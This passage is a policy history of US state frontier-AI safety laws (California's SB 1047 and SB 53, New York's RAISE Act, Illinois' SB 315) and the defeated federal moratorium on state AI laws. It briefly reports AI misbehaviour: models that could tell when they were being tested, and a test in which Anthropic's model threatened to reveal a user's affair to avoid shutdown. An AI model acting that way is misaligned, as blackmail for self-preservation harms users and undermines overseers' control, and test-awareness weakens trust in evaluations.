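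The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. Wiener cited Newsom's concessions when he presented SB 53 to an Assembly committee the next year, reminding members that Newsom had been "very, very clear" that the risks were real, according to a CalMatters transcript.

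### The California working group

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state on regulating AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank that studies foreign policy and increasingly technology. Jennifer Tour Chayes is a dean at Berkeley. Fei-Fei Li, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Four of the report's 23 listed contributors were from Carnegie, and the others were from Stanford and Berkeley. All wrote in a personal capacity, so the recommendations are not Carnegie's official view.

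Despite Li's earlier opposition, the report did not dismiss catastrophic risk. Its contributors included Deborah Raji, who had complained in 2023 that existential risk was distracting the Senate from present harms. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who fears that AI could escape human control; Helen Toner of CSET; and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many predictions of disaster. The final version took no position on any bill.

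Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments needn't wait for observed harm and can also use experiments, simulations and history as evidence of risk. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great damage. They relied on an international report led by Bengio for the current state of the science. That report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. In response, the California group favoured rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reports, because these are useful whether the danger proves large or small.

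They took lessons from three industries. Early technical choices on the internet persisted long after people discovered their risks. Tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking, which left consumers and states poorly informed. Oil companies had studied climate change internally, which showed why governments should verify what an industry says about its own risks. All three cases support disclosure or early action, and a study that started with industries harmed by early regulation might have reached a less confident conclusion. The paper said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It also briefly cited pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that protected people without stifling innovation.

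The final report updated the draft's account of the risks. By June 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. Some models could tell when they were being tested, which made the tests harder to trust. Those models are now old, but the findings mattered because Newsom had demanded policy based on evidence about where AI was heading.

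The report's slogan was "trust but verify", and its main recommendations were these:

- Developers should publish information about their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the source of their data.
- Outside researchers should be able to evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so in good faith.
- Whistleblower protection might need to cover serious risks even where no one has broken the law.
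- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- Legislators should be able to revise the thresholds that decide who is covered, and to replace computing power with another measure if it stops being useful.

### What entered SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. He added duties for developers after the working group published its conclusions, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and quotes the report at length to explain each part.

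The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. A smaller company that trains such a model has to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses.

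SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not set an acceptable level of danger, so a developer could write vague promises and keep them. But the state can now fine a company for breaking a specific promise, which it could not do when safety frameworks were voluntary.

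SB 53 follows the working group most closely on incident reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public may also send in reports. SB 1047 had no channel for the public, so this combination of compulsory and voluntary reports is probably the working group's contribution. Legislators followed its advice on thresholds less closely. The report cautioned against using a company's size to decide who is covered, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, but SB 53 uses company size. The California Chamber, TechNet and another trade association cited this passage of the report against the bill and asked for rules based on a model's risk, although they also objected to the cost of complying.

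Independent evaluation fared worst. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, in line with the working group's emphasis on outside checks, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final votes. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation. Legislators also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and dropped the attorney general's power to update the thresholds. A state department will instead advise the legislature on changes. Under another late change, a company has to report the theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, so the state may learn of a theft too late to prevent the harm.

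Anthropic supported SB 53, saying it would formalise what the leading companies already did. It argued that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. The argument is reasonable, but it also shows that the law required little new of a company like Anthropic. The registered supporters included trade unions, children's advocates, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Parents Television and Media Council. None of the large Washington think tanks registered a position.

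### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. Their bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the amounts SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a model that cost $100 million to train.

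Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat like Newsom, signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the fines. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law weakened New York's because, once California, home to most leading developers, had settled on disclosure, companies could ask Hochul for the same terms. She could grant them without seeming to abandon regulation.

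| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Published, and good enough to satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Published; the developer sets its own standards and must follow them | Much as in California |
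| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks | No separate scheme; general labour law applies |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; damages | For failing to publish, report or follow the framework, and for false statements | Much as in California |
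| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in a July 2025 comparison, before Hochul acted, that state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the quarrel over SB 1047. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the choice of transparency more favourably, as an attempt to gather the information that future AI policy will need. Both readings can be right. Legislators may have settled for disclosure because they could not pass stricter rules, and may still learn enough from it to write them later.

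### Audits in Illinois

Illinois restored one of the provisions that California had cut. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in Chicago on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT, 2026). Legislators had modelled the bill on the California and New York laws, and Pritzker presented it as part of a national framework that states would build themselves. He said Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026).

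Like the other two laws, SB 315 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It also requires an annual independent audit of their safety practices. The bill passed with broad support, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the law takes effect at the start of 2027 and that Illinois is the first state to require such audits, which begin in 2028.

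Without audits, outsiders have only the company's word that it follows its own framework, which is the main weakness of a disclosure law. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if the company promised very little, a clean audit could make it look safer than it is. To address this, the working group proposed letting independent researchers examine the models, but none of the three states requires developers to allow it.

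### Bills from Republicans

Democrats control the legislatures and governorships of all three states, but some Republicans have proposed similar rules elsewhere. In 2025, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced the AI Transparency Act, HB 4668, in Michigan, where her party controls only one legislative chamber. The Carnegie Endowment named it, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the three most significant recent frontier bills. HB 4668 included annual audits, which made it more demanding than SB 53, but it has not become law.

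Utah is a better test because Republicans dominate its politics. Early in 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's Republican leadership that it opposed the bill outright and considered it unfixable. The bill died that session. Having a Republican sponsor and mild requirements did not help, because the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. A Republican president's objection was probably enough to defeat the bill, and no think tank seems to have been decisive.

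R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that states are combining frontier rules with online safety for children in bills like Fiefia's to get around President Trump's order against state AI laws, which made an exception for child protection. This is partly true, but a sponsor can also care about both subjects. Texas, another Republican state, passed an AI law in 2025 that mostly bans harmful purposes, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and does not require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. This approach is much closer to what Thierer and Ball had recommended instead of SB 1047.

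### What free-market critics accepted

Ball changed his assessment as the legislation changed. In August 2025, after serving in the Trump White House and joining the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that the drafters of SB 53 had shown respect for technical reality and some legislative restraint. He still preferred federal rules, but he no longer regarded a California bill on catastrophic risk as a threat to the industry. His case is the clearest evidence that at least some critics on the right had objected mainly to liability rather than to regulating catastrophic risk.

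R Street's "AI Terrible Ten", a list of the worst kinds of state AI legislation, includes frontier safety laws and gives the RAISE Act as the example. R Street warns of "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements. It also attacks California's AI Transparency Act, which is a separate law from SB 53 and covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The paperwork complaint is weaker against frontier laws than against most of the others on the list, because few companies have both a model above the threshold and revenue of $500 million, and the largest of them published safety frameworks before any state required it.

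Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at Stanford's conservative-leaning Hoover Institution, objects mainly to the number of states regulating AI. In *The Regulatory State(s)* (Hoover Institution, 2026), he compares state AI laws to the tolls that medieval German rulers charged ships on the Rhine. Each toll might be bearable, but together they choked trade. So far, California, New York and Illinois have copied one another closely enough that a developer can write one framework for all three and meet the strictest deadline everywhere. The comparison will fit better if states set their own technical standards or their auditors demand different things.

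John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, published by AEI in October 2026, is the most favourable recent assessment from the centre-right. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Free-market advocates often argue that officials write bad technical standards because they know less than companies do, but Bailey uses this argument to support a regulation. The endorsement is Bailey's own and doesn't commit AEI to the state laws. Ball changed position, but Bailey's endorsement is evidence of a similar change only if Bailey had previously opposed transparency. It does show that by late 2026 a scholar at a leading conservative institute could endorse the basic design of SB 53.

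Companies and trade groups also shifted their positions. TechNet and the California Chamber, which had opposed SB 1047, asked only for amendments to SB 53 and thanked Wiener for his changes, though the Chamber of Progress remained opposed. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A company may accept a state law mainly because it hopes for a single federal one in exchange, and the draft Great American AI Act has divided safety advocates because it combines safety rules with limits on state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks. That is accurate for the measure itself, but its supporters have different reasons. Bailey values it as a cautious first step, Anthropic as protection against less careful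 rivals, and many of SB 53's sponsors as the most they could get after the veto.

### How much the institutes changed

The California working group had better, or at least better documented, access to the people who wrote the law than RAND had in 2023. The governor commissioned its advice, the bill's author said he was following it, and the committee's analysis quotes it section by section. But the group did not invent most of SB 53, because published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the threshold of 10^26 operations were all in SB 1047 before Newsom appointed anyone. Safety frameworks started with AI companies and the researchers who test their models, and Anthropic published one in September 2023.

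Judging by the text, the working group deserves credit for smaller things, chiefly the public's right to report incidents and perhaps the attention to models that companies use only internally. Legislators left out advice that would have cost companies more, such as independent evaluation. It is harder to say whether Newsom would have signed a bill like SB 53 without the working group. Some law was likely, since the sponsors had promised to try again, Newsom had promised to work with them, and Anthropic was willing to support a lighter bill. But the working group made it easier for a governor who had vetoed one bill for lacking evidence to sign another without contradicting himself, and without its report the law might have come later or covered less. Carnegie can claim only a share of this influence, because its president and three colleagues worked alongside many academics.

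The evidence that free-market institutes influenced the veto is weaker. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model resembles what Thierer and Ball had written, but OpenAI, the trade associations and Li were making similar arguments and had more access to him. The argument is too general to trace to any one source. The institutes probably had more influence on the legislation that followed, by giving legislators a respectable alternative to liability, though nothing in the record of SB 53 shows that its drafters consulted them.

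Safety advocates reached the drafters more directly, as both sponsors and sources. The committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, on how persuasive AI could damage public debate. It also cites *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that registered in support of the bill. These citations show that staff had read the work, although sponsors who help write a bill can influence it without being cited.

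RAND had no visible role in Sacramento or Albany, but the threshold in Alstott's testimony went from the federal order into SB 1047, and from there into SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The threshold is still in force in California almost two years after Trump revoked the order. Legislators most likely took it from the order and may not have known that a think tank had proposed it.

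## The defeated ban on state AI laws, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024, while California's legislators were debating SB 1047, Adam Thierer of R Street proposed that Congress pause most new state and federal AI regulation. A year later the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, after scholars at Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies had attacked it alongside progressive groups, a trade union and 17 Republican governors.

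### Thierer's "learning period"

Thierer called his idea a "learning period" moratorium. His R Street Institute paper, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, proposed that Congress block any new general regulator for AI, licences for developers, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state or local rules that got in the way of a national market. It did not say how long the moratorium should last. States would keep authority over some traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement, and existing consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply to AI. Thierer expected the moratorium to give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and to let officials find out which problems needed rules before writing any. Thierer (2024) put the proposal to Congress within a week, attaching the paper to his testimony before the Joint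 Economic Committee.

His main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from taxing internet access and from singling out online sales for extra taxes. The comparison holds in two respects. Websites and AI models both reach customers in every state, so one state's rule can impose costs on people elsewhere. The 1998 act also let states keep collecting ordinary sales taxes, much as Thierer would let them apply ordinary consumer law to AI.

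The comparison fails in other respects. The 1998 act covered a few kinds of tax, whereas AI, as Thierer himself wrote, "touches almost every field". The act was initially limited to three years and let states keep the internet access taxes they already had. A state that gives up a tax can raise the money later, but it can't undo a death that a safety rule might have prevented. Congress also kept extending the act and made it permanent in 2016, which is a reason to doubt that a pause on AI laws would have been temporary.

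Thierer also cited a 2004 law that limited federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. This is the closer parallel because it dealt with safety. But the law limited safety rules for passengers, who accept the risk in writing, and left the government free to protect people on the ground. The victims of a weapon that an AI model helped to build would be more like the people on the ground.

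It is also unclear what anyone would learn during a learning period. Thierer wanted to test predictions and policies before making new rules, but a ban on state rules would end most of those tests. California's working group responded to the same uncertainty by favouring rules that produce evidence. Thierer's case is stronger against licensing and broad liability, which could drive small developers out of business before anyone knew whether they were necessary.

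### From R Street's comments to the House bill

In April 2025 Thierer sent the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had asked for advice on privacy and state AI laws. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) would have preferred Congress to override state AI rules comprehensively, but doubted members could agree on a national framework. A moratorium would let them act before they agreed. At a minimum, he wrote, it should stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as the example and mentioned similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. He also wanted to stop laws like Colorado's against discrimination by AI systems.

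The committee released its own text little more than five weeks later, on a Sunday night in May, and approved it on 14 May. Thierer defended the provision before one of the committee's subcommittees on 21 May, a week after that approval and the day before the whole House voted, so his testimony can't have inspired it. He told members that American companies risked being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state rules, and that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. He also pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium.

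Thierer told a reporter that he "didn't author any of the language" before Congress, according to an article excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The rest of the record suggests that he had a modest influence. He published first, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him with suggesting the idea. The committee that wrote the provision had his comments. But the provision left federal rules unchanged, set a ten-year term where he had named none, and covered almost every kind of automated decision.

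The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it. The companies and advisers would probably have sought some limit on state laws without R Street. Thierer most plausibly contributed the idea of making it a pause, which requires Congress to agree on much less than a national AI law would. The day before the Senate vote, Bradley (2025), the chief policy officer of the US Chamber of Commerce, used Thierer's vocabulary when he called for a "national learning period". Thierer had earlier served on the Chamber's AI commission.

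### Ten years, broadband money, then five years

The House version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that a state could still enforce a law that made AI easier to use, or one that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the drafters also exempted laws with criminal penalties shortly before the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

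For example, Utah has a law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users. Because the law singles out AI, Utah probably could not have enforced it until 2035 under the ban. The state could still have used general consumer law against a chatbot company that deceived a patient.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes if opponents filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars budget bills from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His text of 5 June applied it to states that took funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, noted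 that Cruz's text dropped the exemption for criminal laws, and expected the text to have much the same practical effect as the House version.

A later draft added $500 million in new money, 1.2 percent of the programme's total, and Cruz said the condition applied only to states that took some of it. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) disagreed, arguing that the Commerce Department could take back money it had promised to a state and attach the ban when it promised the money again. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the draft on 21 June but soon asked for a rewrite. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), the new draft of 27 June dealt with nearly all of the broadband problem.

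On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's leading Republican critic. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on deceptive business practices, children's safety online, child sexual abuse material, and people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn particularly wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it exempted. Nearly every child safety rule puts some burden on companies, such as checking users' ages, and courts would have had to decide which burdens were undue or disproportionate.

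| Version | Length | How it would have worked | Laws that states could still enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, May 2024 | Not set | Limits on new federal, state and local AI rules | Existing general laws; some rules in fields such as insurance |
| House, 22 May 2025 | Ten years | Direct ban on enforcement | Laws that help AI, treat it like comparable systems, or carry criminal penalties |
| Senate, June 2025 | Ten years | Condition on federal money | Much the same, but without the exemption for criminal penalties in the first draft |
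| Cruz and Blackburn, 29 June 2025 | Five years | Condition on federal money | Also laws on child safety, likeness and deception, unless the burden on AI was "undue" |

Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

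That margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Cruz himself voted to remove it, though he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. The real contest may have been very close. Assuming that all 47 Democrats and allied independents wanted the ban removed, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had asked the majority leader to take it out, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. If no other Republican had joined these four, losing Blackburn would have produced a tie, and the amendment would have failed. Once she changed her mind, the ban's remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it.

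### The Institute for Family Studies poll

Republican senators had reasons to support the ban, since technology companies and the White House's technology advisers wanted it and it was part of President Trump's main bill. But the conservative Institute for Family Studies gave them evidence that their voters did not want it.

On 18 June, YouGov, on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed a law from Congress that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55 percent opposed the ban, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were unsure. Opponents outnumbered supporters among Kamala Harris's voters and, by more than 20 points, among Donald Trump's, though Trump's voters were more often unsure than Harris's. Among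 voters aged 18 to 34, 70 percent were against and 10 percent in favour, according to an article in Compact by two of the institute's staff.

Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error on a share *p* of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *n* = 763, the margin is 3.5 points on the 55 percent and 2.7 points on the 18 percent. The 37-point lead has a wider margin, about 5.5 points, because an error that raises one share tends to lower the other. If about half the sample had voted for Trump, the margin on the lead in that group would be roughly 8 points, far less than 20. YouGov draws its samples from volunteers and weights them, so the true uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to change the result.

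The wording is a more serious weakness. The question described the House version, although the Senate was by then considering a condition on federal money. It used the word "block" and did not mention conflicting state laws, competition with China, or the general laws that would have stayed in force. Support for the ban might have been higher if the question had begun with any of these. With 27 percent unsure, many voters had probably not thought about the matter. The poll is good evidence that the ban had no popular following on the right, but much weaker evidence that voters firmly opposed it.

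Politicians and campaigners could still use the poll. By 25 June the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had included it in a list of Republican objections to the ban. The list also quoted Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who called the ban a "poison pill" and threatened to vote against the whole bill if it came back to the House with the ban still in it. Greene had voted for the bill in May without knowing it contained the ban.

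### Heritage on broadband and the states

Heritage's staff speak with one voice, so their articles against the ban represent the institute's position. Their most original argument was that Cruz's version would punish the wrong states. In The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that Heritage founded, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry compared two states' broadband awards with their annual budgets. California stood to receive $1.9 billion, about 0.6 percent of the roughly $327 billion it spends a year. New York's award was $664.6 million, about 0.3 percent of its budget of about $254 billion. Both states could refuse the money and keep their AI laws, but a poor, rural and usually Republican state would have to accept it and stop enforcing its own.

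This was a clever argument to put to Republicans, because it accepted their aim of keeping California from setting rules for the country and showed how the ban could fail to achieve it. It did not work against the House version, which applied to every state. Under the draft of 27 June, poor states had less broadband money at risk, but California had even less reason to give up its laws for a share of $500 million, so the argument still held. The institute's staff used it in their *Compact* article and credited Heritage. Whether it changed any senator's vote is unknown.

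Heritage's second argument was federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, described states as laboratories that discover which rules work, and objected that Congress would block their laws without offering any protection of its own. Cochrane also thought the definition of an automated decision system was wide enough to cover TikTok's recommendations. If so, the ban could have blocked laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age checks on social media. Thierer and his co-author, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, replied that general laws would survive. That is true of a law against fraud but less certain for a law on recommendation feeds, because hardly any comparable service works without an algorithm.

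Heritage also argued that the ban would harm children. Tutor (2025), in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, counted 38 states that had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and warned that the ban might prevent the other 12 from doing the same. This was a sound objection to Cruz's first text, but it would have been a weaker one to the bill the House passed, which exempted laws with criminal penalties.

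But Heritage did not defend every state AI law. Cochrane wrote that Congress should not "throw out federalism with the 'doomer' bathwater", and suggested narrow federal limits on bills modelled on California's and Colorado's. Thierer had said that a moratorium should at least stop frontier-model laws. So although Heritage and R Street took opposite sides on the ban, both wanted Congress to restrict the kind of state law that deals most directly with catastrophic risk.

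### The progressive case

Progressive institutes objected mainly to what companies could do to people while the ban lasted. Data & Society listed discrimination in government programmes, landlords' use of algorithms to set rents, and intimate images that AI generates without consent. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, focused on the condition attached to the broadband money. In an article excerpted in the institute's *One Big Beautiful Bill Could Block AI Regulations for 10 Years*, Kak said that legislators from rural districts, "Republican or Democrat", would have to choose between broadband and protecting their constituents from AI. Heritage made a similar argument but also complained about California.

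The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, went further and suggested that the ban might be illegal, because federal law overrides state law only where the two conflict. This is doubtful, since Congress has often expressly overridden state rules while putting little in their place, as it did when it deregulated airlines in 1978. The centre had a better argument when it objected on political grounds that such an important policy had been put in a bill so large that party members would feel obliged to support it.

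Left and right came closest to agreement in opposing the five-year compromise. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) said the clause on undue burdens made the compromise's exemptions "meaningless". On his programme, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis called the same clause a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Cantwell's staff placed the two statements one after the other in a list issued by the Senate Commerce Committee.

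### What the opponents had in common

Cantwell's staff had earlier collected 20 statements against the ban, ten in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and ten in its *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The statements came from Heritage, the Institute for Family Studies, Data & Society, the Teamsters union, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators, among others.

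None of the 20 statements mentions catastrophic risk. Five mention children and one mentions artists. About half defend the states' authority to act for its own sake, though this is harder to count because every statement concerns state laws. Most of the others describe harms to consumers, workers, patients or tenants.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to warning about frontier AI. He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year ban was far too long. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 because of catastrophic risk, but in opposing the ban it talked about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly.

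These lists are not a fair sample of what the opponents believed, because Cantwell needed Republican votes and her staff chose short extracts. The extract from Amodei's article, for example, omits the opening, which described a test in which Anthropic's own model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. But the selection indicates that the people trying to defeat the ban thought children, fraud and states' rights would persuade more senators than loss of control. Blackburn gave similar reasons afterwards in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, writing that the vote had protected children, creators and conservatives.

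Heritage and Public Citizen both opposed the ban and wanted states to keep their child safety laws. But the ban's opponents did not agree about catastrophic risk, and many would have disagreed about which other state laws to keep. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not even object to federal preemption in principle. Still, people worried about catastrophic risk gained a great deal from the vote, because the House's ban would have made California's SB 53 unenforceable before Newsom signed it.

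### The reply about a patchwork

Supporters of the moratorium answered that 50 sets of rules would be worse than none. Even if only New York and Illinois passed their frontier bills, Frazier and Thierer argued, developers would face two sets of reports and audits. A large company might be able to bear the cost, they wrote, but it would soon add up for smaller laboratories and start-ups. They said a moratorium would not leave people unprotected, because federal law and general state law would still apply.

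The patchwork of state laws is a problem, but supporters of the ban overstated it. The figure of 1,000 bills counts proposals, most of which never become law. Frontier AI laws apply to very few companies, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois eventually passed are much alike. The argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans.

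Free-market writers had a stronger answer to conservatives who cited federalism. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* argued that a vote against the moratorium would "empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville". Companies rarely build a separate product for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the rest, and Tennessee's voters have no say in what California decides. Heritage replied that Cruz's version would not restrain California anyway. This was a good objection to that version, but it did not solve the problem of one state setting rules for others.

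An article published by AEI added that state laws let members of Congress avoid hard decisions by pointing to activity in the states, so blocking those laws would increase the pressure to pass a federal one. A ban seems at least as likely to have reduced that pressure. Companies ask Congress for national rules largely because they dislike following many state ones, and a ten-year ban would have given them most of what they wanted without any federal rules.

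Thierer's next proposal gave more detail on what should replace the state laws. On 18 September 2025 Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try the moratorium again or override particular kinds of state law. He wanted to override laws on frontier companies and models first, arguing that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. He wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of frontier models instead, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

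## Attempts to trade federal safety rules for limits on state law, 2025 to 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill roughly along the lines that R Street's Adam Thierer had suggested the previous September. It offered AI companies relief from state laws on developing models in return for federal audits, incident reports and minimum standards. Many of the groups that had helped defeat the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws opposed the exchange, including some whose purpose was to win rules like these.

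### The December order and the White House's terms

By the end of 2025 Congress had twice refused to block state AI laws, first in the Senate vote of July and then when Republicans left a similar provision out of the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying both sides were "kind of dug in". On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge the state laws in court. The order also put some of the states' broadband money at risk, as Ted Cruz's defeated text had done. Trump still needed Congress, because a president can't repeal a state law. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that the order therefore also directed White House advisers to recommend a federal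 law overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy.

The White House sent Congress its national AI framework in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would override state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI in schools and policing. They could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

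This offered little to people worried about catastrophic risk, who would give up state laws on frontier AI in exchange for a national standard that the White House wanted to keep as light as possible. One of the main objections to the 2025 compromise had also been to the word "undue".

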